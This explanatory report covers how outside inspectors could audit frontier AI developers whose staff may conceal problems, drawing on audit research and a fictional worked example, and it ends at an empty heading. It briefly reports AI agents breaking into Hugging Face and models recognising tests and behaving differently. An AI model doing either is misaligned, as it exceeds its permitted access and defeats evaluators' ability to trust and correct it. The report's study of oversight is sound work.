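# On-site inspection of AI developers when staff may conceal problems

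## What an on-site inspection of an AI developer is

In an on-site inspection of an AI developer, outsiders examine the company while working at its premises or inside its internal computer systems, with access to its staff, records and machines. The companies concerned are frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote independent audits of these companies (Fortune, 2026). He and his co-authors count a company as a frontier developer if it trains, or substantially extends, a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best available.

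Inspections of this kind are new. Before the summer of 2026, outsiders mostly tested models that AI companies made available to them. That summer, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the companies came under pressure to let outsiders see more. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

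The terms evaluation, audit and inspection overlap. An evaluation is any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI model or the organisation behind it, such as asking a model a thousand chemistry questions and scoring its answers. In an audit, a qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives an assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. An auditor can do some of this using documents sent by the company being audited (the auditee), but an inspector has to visit the company or at least log in to its systems. A thorough audit of an AI developer would use both evaluations and inspections.

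### What an inspector would examine

An inspector would naturally start with the models, and a developer has more of them than the public sees. It keeps saved copies from different stages of training (checkpoints), research models, previews for selected partners, versions tuned for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Each model runs within a system of instructions, filters, monitoring and connections to other software. Loosening one filter or adding one tool can change what a model does in practice, even if the model itself stays the same. So an inspector has to establish which configuration is actually running and whether it matches the one that was tested.

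Inspectors next check how much computing hardware the company has, how well the company guards it, and what the company uses it for. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so if a company cannot account for a large block of it, the cause may be poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed model.

Governance covers the people and procedures that decide what the company trains and releases. An inspector would want to know who can approve a training run, who can approve or stop a release, and what happens when a safety team objects. Release checklists, decision records and incident reports show how the company means to work, and interviews may show whether it follows them in practice. Understanding governance also helps an inspector judge how far to trust other evidence. An inspector who knows who wrote a document and what the writer stood to gain from it can more easily spot what is missing.

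Findings in these areas go out of date at different rates. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expect conclusions about governance to last longest, because decision rights rarely change. These expectations are based on reasoning rather than measurement, but they are a practical reason to inspect the organisation as well as its products.

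### Testing a model and inspecting a company

In the usual outside test, an evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and analyses the responses. The results can lead a developer to add safeguards or postpone a release. But evaluators who spoke to NPR doubted how well such results predict behaviour outside the test, and worried that models increasingly recognise tests and behave accordingly. Testing time is also short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard under which 20 or more are often necessary.

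More days would help with some of this, but not with a model that the company never handed over. Brundage and his co-authors describe how an audit can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but still be wrong about the company, because a riskier model is running elsewhere inside it. Similarly, a company may defend its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, poorly protected on an internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. A tester who sees only the public service would have no reason to suspect the weakness.

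Internal use of unreleased models is the clearest example of something only an inspection of the organisation can reveal. A company's engineers may work with a model for months before the public hears of it, perhaps with fewer restrictions. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues judged that the external checks then in place largely did not cover the risks of this internal use.

A first substantial look came in 2026, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It learned of three recent unreleased Anthropic models, which had finished training between July and October (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Staff were already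 using the most capable internal model.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, whereas Anthropic's published documentation for an earlier model gave 1.7. METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of those newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. It was more useful to discover that the models existed and that staff were using them.

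METR also checked one of Anthropic's own safety judgements. Anthropic had published a report in August 2026 on the risks of automating AI research, and METR read a private version alongside other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report and products would have had much less evidence for that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully retrace the work.

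### Two kinds of independence

People who ask whether an audit is independent usually mean the inspector's independence from the company. They want to know whether the company pays the inspector or can withhold the next contract, and whether the inspector owns shares in the company. METR does fairly well on this, though not perfectly. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies do give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

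Evidence can also be more or less independent of the company's staff. One way to gauge this is to ask whether a fact would still reach the inspector if the people who know it preferred that it didn't. METR was in a weaker position here, because Anthropic supplied the data, its employees gave the interviews, and even the names METR uses for the unreleased models came from Anthropic. None of this suggests that anybody misled METR, but a determined effort to leave something out might have succeeded, however scrupulous METR was.

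An honest inspector's confidence in a finding can vary greatly depending on the evidence available. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a company trained an undeclared large model in September. The weakest evidence is a manager's signed statement that it did not. A table of computing use is better, but an employee prepared it. The inspector could read the logs directly, though employees administer the machines that keep them. A record from an outside data-centre operator would be harder for staff to alter, if the operator has no reason to help them.

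Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared auditing across nine industries and treated auditors' independence as separate from their access to data, technology, offices and staff. Inspectors need this access to gather independent evidence, but it is not enough, because employees can remove or alter records before an inspector sees them. The paper's account of cybersecurity audits in American nuclear energy shows that this problem persists even where the state is in charge, because public bodies judge the results but share the collection of evidence with the industry's internal auditors.

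An evaluator at an AI company can also have one kind of independence without the other. Accenture, a consulting firm, is to embed evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic, but it also works with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, as NPR noted. It may therefore see more than METR did but have more reason to be tactful about what it sees. OpenAI's outside assessors can receive source code and model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research, one of those assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

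An internal audit function is a unit of the company that checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues say it is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, although a company may outsource some or all of the work. It can see more than most outsiders, and for longer, but it answers to the board, whereas an external inspection is meant to give assurance to people outside the company.

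### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit can support. The levels differ in how much the auditors see and how much they must take on trust. An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of internal logs, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights.

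| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it assumes about the company's honesty | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Company statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable; early pilots complete |
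| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety files, records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | The company is not actively deceiving the auditors, and the samples are representative | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
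| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; all relevant staff; internal safety communications | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Little, but monitoring must work as intended and at least one auditor must be honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
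| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice visits and interviews; several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | None; the design expects a well-funded company to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

The costs are rough guesses and are presented as such. The detection column lists what auditors with this access should be able to find, but it isn't based on a trial of the four levels with planted problems.

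AAL-1 and AAL-2, the scale's two lower levels, are mainly for finding unintentional error, not deliberate deception. The scale takes this distinction from financial auditing, which separates error from fraud. An AAL-1 auditor cannot expect to detect intentional concealment of any kind. In the areas they examine, AAL-2 auditors depend less on staff because they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which might reveal mild dishonesty, such as staff publishing only the flattering results. But a secret training run, or concealment that staff have kept up for a long time, could fall entirely outside the sample.

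AAL-3 is the lowest level designed to catch most concealment. Its designers accept that when the stakes are very high, a party that expects the company to exploit every opening would not rely on it. They designed AAL-4 for that party, drawing partly on arms control, with uses in mind such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and the dates in the table depended on significant investment starting soon.

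Fortune described AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already allowed at the time. METR's later work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 in its length and its use of internal data and interviews. The match is only approximate, because METR was studying the speed of research more than safety controls and, as Lorica notes, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. OpenAI's list of pre-approved staff would not satisfy AAL-3, which requires that auditors be able to interview everyone relevant.

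Brundage and his co-authors suggest higher levels where a company has strong incentives to cut corners, and they think competition between AI developers creates such incentives. For the near term, however, they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. At both levels, auditors still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them.

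## Working out who might conceal problems, and why

Before they arrive, inspectors can check how safe that assumption is by working out who at the company would know about a problem and what each of them would lose if it came out. Much of this information is in routine paperwork. An organisation chart shows who does which job, and the equity plan and bonus rules show what the company rewards. Lists of contractors and recent leavers identify other people who may know as much as current employees.

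Inspectors will find it easier to start from a fact that might be concealed than from a person who might conceal it. Suppose the question is again whether a company trained a large undeclared model. If it did, somebody had to approve the budget, reserve the machines, prepare the data, restart the run when it crashed, and test the result. The inspector notes which group does each job, what its members would lose or gain by disclosure, and how hard it would be for them to hide the training. The inspector then looks for two sources of evidence held by people who don't share a motive to conceal it. If the training team and the data-centre operator would both suffer from disclosure, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

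An assessment of who has a motive to conceal problems only helps an inspector decide which statements need support from other sources. A motive is not evidence of concealment, and many people who have one have nothing to hide. The assessment will also contain mistakes, so the inspector should expect to revise it during the visit.

### Four grades of concealment

Concealment is any act or silence by staff that keeps a relevant fact from inspectors. Levels of concealment differ mainly in how much cooperation they need.

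| Grade | What happens | People needed | Planning | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | An employee knows a relevant fact and doesn't volunteer it | One, though many may do it separately | None | Almost none in an interview, but the fact usually remains in logs, invoices and messages |
| Slanted answers | An employee says true things that mislead, such as describing the tested version of a model and leaving out the one in daily use | One or a few | Little, often on the spot | Answers narrower than the question; two people's accounts of one event that don't fit together |
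| Individual falsification | One person alters or invents a record, such as a test score | One, with the right access | Some, because other copies may exist | Mismatches with backups, edit histories and systems that the person doesn't control |
| Coordinated deception directed by management | Managers settle on a false account and have staff maintain it | Everyone whose ordinary work would contradict the account | A lot, for as long as the inspection lasts | Instructions, matching phrases, missing folders, and staff who know about the instruction |

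A large secret can last even when many employees know it, though people often argue otherwise. Suppose 40 people know about the undeclared model, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling the inspector. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If each person's chance is 0.2%, this falls to about 8%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since the 40 may hold the same shares, answer to the same managers, and each assume that a colleague will speak. An order to lie probably makes each of them more likely to talk, because it gives them something plainly wrong to report. If they stay silent, there is no such order to report, and many people can do this without ever discussing it.

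Managers can also limit how many people know about a problem. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, by Collier, describes Zheng's research on rewards for reporting misconduct. In Zheng's analysis, very high rewards make reporting less likely because employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. An inspector who finds that unusually few people knew about a major project should therefore ask why.

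In *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, Makridis and Zhou inferred from employees' ratings of their companies that staff in the headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers, have more private information while misconduct is going on. Others may hear of it only when the public does. Adding the ratings to a model that predicted misconduct from financial data raised the share of variation it explained from 6.2% to 16.2%, so employees who keep quiet about misconduct may still leave a faint sign of it in how they rate the company. Because most of the variation remained unexplained, a run of bad reviews at an AI developer would justify more questions but little else.

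### What each group knows and stands to lose

Leaders know the budget, the release dates and the objections they overruled, though they may not know which version of a model is running on which machine. They have the most money at stake. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, puts the holdings of each of Anthropic's seven founders at more than $20 billion. A damaging disclosure could also delay a product, bring in regulators or end a career. But a leader who discloses early gets some protection if the problem later causes harm, and a clean inspection helps with customers. Only leaders can direct a coordinated deception, so their assurances need more independent evidence than anyone else's.

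Researchers who train models know about the training runs, the shortcuts taken, and model behaviour that was never publicly documented. Many hold equity, and the field is small enough that a reputation for talking to outsiders could hurt their job prospects. Speaking up might give them a safer product and a clear conscience. They are most likely to conceal problems by staying silent, since they can tell themselves that the matter is someone else's responsibility. Those who score the tests also have the access needed to falsify results.

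Safety staff have the most mixed motives. They know which tests went badly and which of their objections the company rejected, and an inspector's finding could support those objections. But an inspector may also find flaws in their own work. Some may believe their employer is more careful than its competitors and that a scandal would help a less careful rival. They may also fear losing their jobs. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the researchers linked their dismissal to their outspokenness or their work with outsiders, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

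Security staff know about break-ins, who can copy the model weights, and how long logs are kept. The discovery of a breach often exposes their own failure, and they may administer the logs that would reveal it, so they can falsify records alone more easily than almost anyone else. But a serious finding could get them the budget they have been asking for. Lawyers see incident reports, disputes with staff and drafts of awkward disclosures. Their profession requires them to keep a client's confidences, so inspectors can infer little from a lawyer's silence about whether anything is wrong.

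Data-centre operators know how many machines a customer used, when it used them and how much power they drew, but may not know what the customer trained. An outside operator may also depend heavily on the developer's business, which would make it a less independent witness than it appears. Anthropic has disclosed compute and infrastructure commitments of about $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). A supplier with even a small part of that would be reluctant to embarrass the customer. The main benefit it might gain from openness is protection against legal trouble of its own.

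Testing contractors know which version they received, how long they had it, and what changed between their draft and the published report. They could lose the next contract or, if they work unpaid as METR does, their early access. They also depend on their reputation for independence, and a contractor caught hiding a result has little left to offer. These two pressures probably lead contractors to soften their wording, which belongs with slanted answers.

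Data-labelling workers write and rate the examples that teach a model how to respond. They may see outputs from an unreleased model, or instructions that show what the developer wants from it, without knowing the model's name. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Nairobi employed by the subcontractor Sama labelled material for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour, and some complained that the nature of the tasks was unclear. Such workers usually have no shares to protect, and disclosure might bring them better conditions, but they can easily lose the work. Inspectors can miss them because they don't appear on the developer's staff list.

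### Evidence that pay affects silence

Accounting research gives some support to the claim that equity encourages silence. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied the stock options that companies gave to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable when the share price rises above that price. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so an employee with options who exposes it is likely to lose money.

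The sample came from 784 shareholder class actions against 663 firms between 1996 and 2011, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to Columbia Business School (2016). The researchers compared these firms with all the others in a database of executive pay that faced no such allegation.

Posner (2016) reports that, during the violations, the accused firms granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their outstanding shares, against 1.62% at the comparison firms. Accused firms with no employee whistleblower granted 2.44%, against 1.37% at those with one. Total holdings were also higher at the firms without a whistleblower, at 6.14% of shares against 3.47%.

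These differences are large, but the study cannot establish that the options caused the silence. The accused firms were already granting 2.17% before the violations began, so much of their gap with other firms predates the violations. The sample also contains only alleged misreporting that came to light, so it would miss any firm whose staff successfully kept quiet. Call and colleagues describe the evidence as circumstantial because they could not observe why employees did or did not speak. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, makes the same criticism, finds the evidence puzzling in several respects, and calls for research that rules out other explanations.

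*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies managed their earnings more when ordinary staff received more option pay. Neither an overvalued share price nor a shortage of cash, which might lead a company both to pay staff in options and to misreport, explained the link. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, which is mildly encouraging for inspectors. But the study did not measure whether employees kept quiet.

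The comparison with AI developers is loose. False financial accounts directly affect a share price, whereas a hidden safety problem affects it only if disclosure would delay a product, drive away customers or bring in regulators. Call and colleagues also counted employees who took a complaint outside the company on their own initiative. Answering an inspector's direct question takes less initiative, so equity may have less effect on whether employees do it.

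Employees who own no shares can still lose income when a problem is exposed. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, a working paper that combines US Census data with enforcement records, finds that employees of fraudulent firms lost about 50% of cumulative annual wages compared with a matched sample. Many of them presumably had nothing to do with the fraud. An employee who knows about a problem therefore has a reason to hope nobody else finds it, even if they did nothing wrong.

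### How much equity is at stake in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At the end of September, holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested through service, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Weinberg reports that an employee granted options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now, on average, have about $66 million of stock once it vests.

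Anthropic's filing doesn't show how the wealth is distributed, and outside estimates differ. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), citing CNN, reports that about 5,100 people, or 96% of the staff, have stakes above $1 million. Part of the gap may be because Sacra counted only vested equity. Joining early matters more than rank, so an inspector who relies on job titles would misjudge who has the most to lose. An assistant hired in 2022 may have more at stake than a senior manager hired this year.

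Staff cannot sell all their shares at once, so they still have a stake in the price. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days. An employee who learns of a serious problem before selling could therefore lose money if disclosing it lowers the share price. The same policy is meant to let executives discuss sensitive matters more freely with staff, so it could also increase the number of people who know about a problem.

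Employees who plan to give their shares away can also have a financial motive to conceal problems. Anthropic's founders have encouraged employees to pledge shares to charity, with the company matching the gift, and someone who has pledged shares to a malaria charity may still want the share price to stay up.

Equity matters at other developers too. SpaceX, which has its own AI division, listed in June 2026, and 24 Chasa reports that about 4,400 of its 22,000 staff became millionaires. OpenAI has no plan to list before 2027, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic định giá 1.500 tỷ USD trong đợt chào bán cổ phiếu* (2026). Its employees can't sell their shares on a public market, so the company's own equity rules matter more to them.

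### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and even admitting it existed was a violation, according to the report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, known as vested equity. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide.

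Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He acknowledged that the exit papers contained a provision for cancelling it, but said he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo noted that Altman and other senior executives had reportedly signed some of the documents with such provisions. Signing a document doesn't prove that he had read it, but this case shows why an inspector should ask for signed originals as well as an executive's recollection.

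On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also apologised for not acting sooner, and promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and stop enforcing existing non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. It released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations unless these were mutual, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

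OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, but a threat to someone's savings can be enough to keep them quiet. The following month, current and former AI employees published a letter asking for whistleblower protection, but their public allegations were thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that agreements with the company might explain this, though the employees may also have had little more to allege. An outsider could not tell which, so an inspector needs to read the contracts of former staff before treating their silence as reassuring.

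### Staff who want more scrutiny

Looking only at financial incentives would make AI companies seem more united than they are. In July 2026, employees of several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures within a day. An earlier copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026), contains 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

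Some signatories used their comments to ask for more openness. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more transparency about frontier training and internal deployment. His colleague Brandon Houghton warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities "beyond independent scrutiny". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen the pace of AI pressure companies to cut corners on safety. An inspector might reasonably expect people who write such things under their own names to answer questions willingly.

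Signing the open letter was not very risky, however. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* records that OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman was saying the industry might have to pace development. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the copied list, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous.

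Another letter went more against the employers' commercial interests. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure for looser limits on AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. Both letters are good evidence that many staff care about more than their employers' commercial success. But the letters concern public policy, and someone who signs one may still say nothing about a failed test on his own team. Inspectors can take the letters as a sign that willing witnesses exist, without assuming that those witnesses know about the particular problem or will volunteer it.

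### A worked example

Tarnbrook is a fictional developer with 800 employees and a share listing due in four months. It rents its computing power from a single data-centre operator. The inspectors want to know whether Tarnbrook trained a large model in the spring and left it off its declared list.

The inspectors score each group from 0 to 3 on two scales. For knowledge, 3 means that members would know about the run and its purpose, 2 that they would see a clear sign of it, and 1 that they might see a fragment. For motive to conceal, 3 means that members could lose a fortune or a career through disclosure, 2 that they could suffer a serious loss, and 1 that their loss would be small or roughly balanced by reasons to speak. The inspectors rank the groups by knowledge first and then by motive. The scores are judgements for ordering the groups, not probabilities, so multiplying them would suggest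 false precision.

| Rank | Group at Tarnbrook | Knowledge | Motive to conceal | Reason for the motive score | Likeliest grade | Evidence to compare with their account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders | 3 | 3 | The listing could fail | Coordinated deception | Board papers and supplier invoices |
| 2 | Training researchers | 3 | 2 | Large unvested equity, though several have called publicly for oversight | Silence | Job records from the computing cluster |
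| 3= | Security and legal staff | 2 | 2 | Equity, professional secrecy, and blame for weak controls | Silence; falsified logs at worst | Copies of logs outside their control |
| 3= | Data-centre operator | 2 | 2 | Tarnbrook is its largest customer | Slanted answers | Electricity bills from the power company |
| 5 | Safety staff | 2 | 1 | Equity, but also frustration at being left out of decisions | Silence | Test requests and internal objections |
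| 6 | Testing contractor | 1 | 2 | Its contract is up for renewal | Slanted answers | Its original draft and the version it received |
| 7 | Data-labelling workers | 1 | 1 | No equity, but they could lose the work | Silence | Dated task instructions from the subcontractor |

The inspectors would therefore look for records that the leaders and the training team don't control, and would treat the operator's figures with some caution. They would approach the safety staff early, because that group may have seen a clear sign of the run and has less reason to hide it. They would also ask the labelling workers a few questions, despite their low rank. If those workers rated answers from an unfamiliar model in June, the date would be hard to reconcile with Tarnbrook's list.

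The ranking depends on what the inspectors are asking. If they were asking whether Tarnbrook had dropped an unfavourable safety result, the testing contractor's knowledge score could rise to 3 and the data-centre operator's would fall to 0. The safety staff might then have a stronger motive to conceal, because the missing result could be their own.

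## Appointing and paying the inspectors

The Tarnbrook ranking helps only if the inspectors act on it. If Tarnbrook chose them, pays their fee and will decide next year whether to rehire them, they have a reason not to press its leaders for board papers and supplier invoices.

### How a dependent inspector overlooks things

An inspector can help a client without lying. Any inspection involves dozens of small choices about how hard to look, such as whether to accept a summary in place of the logs or interview a second person after a vague answer. An inspector who wants to keep the client will tend to make these choices in the client's favour, perhaps without noticing. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot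 stay impartial. This leniency most helps staff who keep quiet or slant their answers, because one more question might have exposed them.

Competition between inspectors can make the problem worse. A company that chooses its own inspector can pick one known for mild reports, and other inspectors will notice who gets hired. Doing other work for the same client adds to the pressure. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Duflo and colleagues describe broader evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies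 plausibly had more business at stake.

The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. Let V be the profit an inspector expects from keeping the client, and c the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing it. Let P be what the inspector loses if an overlooked problem later comes to light, and d the chance that it does. Overlooking the problem pays when

c × V > d × P

Suppose a client is worth $2 million to the inspector and an honest report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the inspector $600,000 on average. If an unreported problem has a 5% chance of coming to light and would then cost the inspector $5 million, the expected penalty for silence is $250,000, so the inspector is better off staying silent. If a second team's checks raise that chance to 20%, the expected penalty rises to $1 million, which is more than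 the cost of reporting honestly.

This calculation helps to sort the remedies, though few inspectors would make it. Random assignment and payment from a common pool reduce c, because the client can no longer reward a mild report with another contract. Limits on other business, cooling-off periods and rotation reduce V. Cooling-off periods stop an inspector from moving straight to a job at the client, and rotation ends the relationship after a fixed time. Back-checks, in which someone independently repeats part of the inspector's work, raise d, and paying inspectors for accuracy raises P.

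### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested several of these remedies together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons.

The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. An audit could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so some auditors were presumably making readings up.

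The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new audit terms for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the usual terms.

| | Ordinary terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
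| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the back-checks |

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged these scores separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 meant the auditor and the back-check agreed. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept average pay at 45,000.

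To find out how honest ordinary audits were, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of plants still audited on the old terms. For airborne particles, ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading looks compliant but not suspiciously good. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance, and auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks.

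Auditors on the new terms were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their pollution readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those of auditors on the old terms. They still reported some false readings. For particles, they placed 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants on the new terms, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest firms joining the scheme. This suggests that an inspector who is honest with one client may not be honest with another who pays on different terms.

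A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for such plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. The plants therefore had good reason to clean up once they expected the regulator to get accurate readings. An accurate report on an AI developer might change less if nobody with similar powers acts on it.

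The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip it.

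The experiment tested whether auditors reported honestly, which is only part of the problem at an AI developer. An auditor who was willing to take a reading could find the evidence in the chimney or the waste pipe, but an inspector looking for an undeclared model may depend on staff to learn that it exists. Better terms of appointment and pay would encourage the inspector to keep looking without giving staff any reason to disclose the model.

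### What factory audits add

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply larger companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had visited the factory before, and when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

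This study was observational, and the researchers had no back-check to establish how many violations each factory really had, so differences in reported violations could partly reflect differences between factories. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat result, and the one on repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors as well as firms. Rotation alone is unlikely to be enough, since Gujarat's ordinary auditors gave so many false passes despite the three-year limit. The findings on training and experience also matter for AI, because even a fully independent auditor may not know what to look for.

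### Which remedies could work for AI developers

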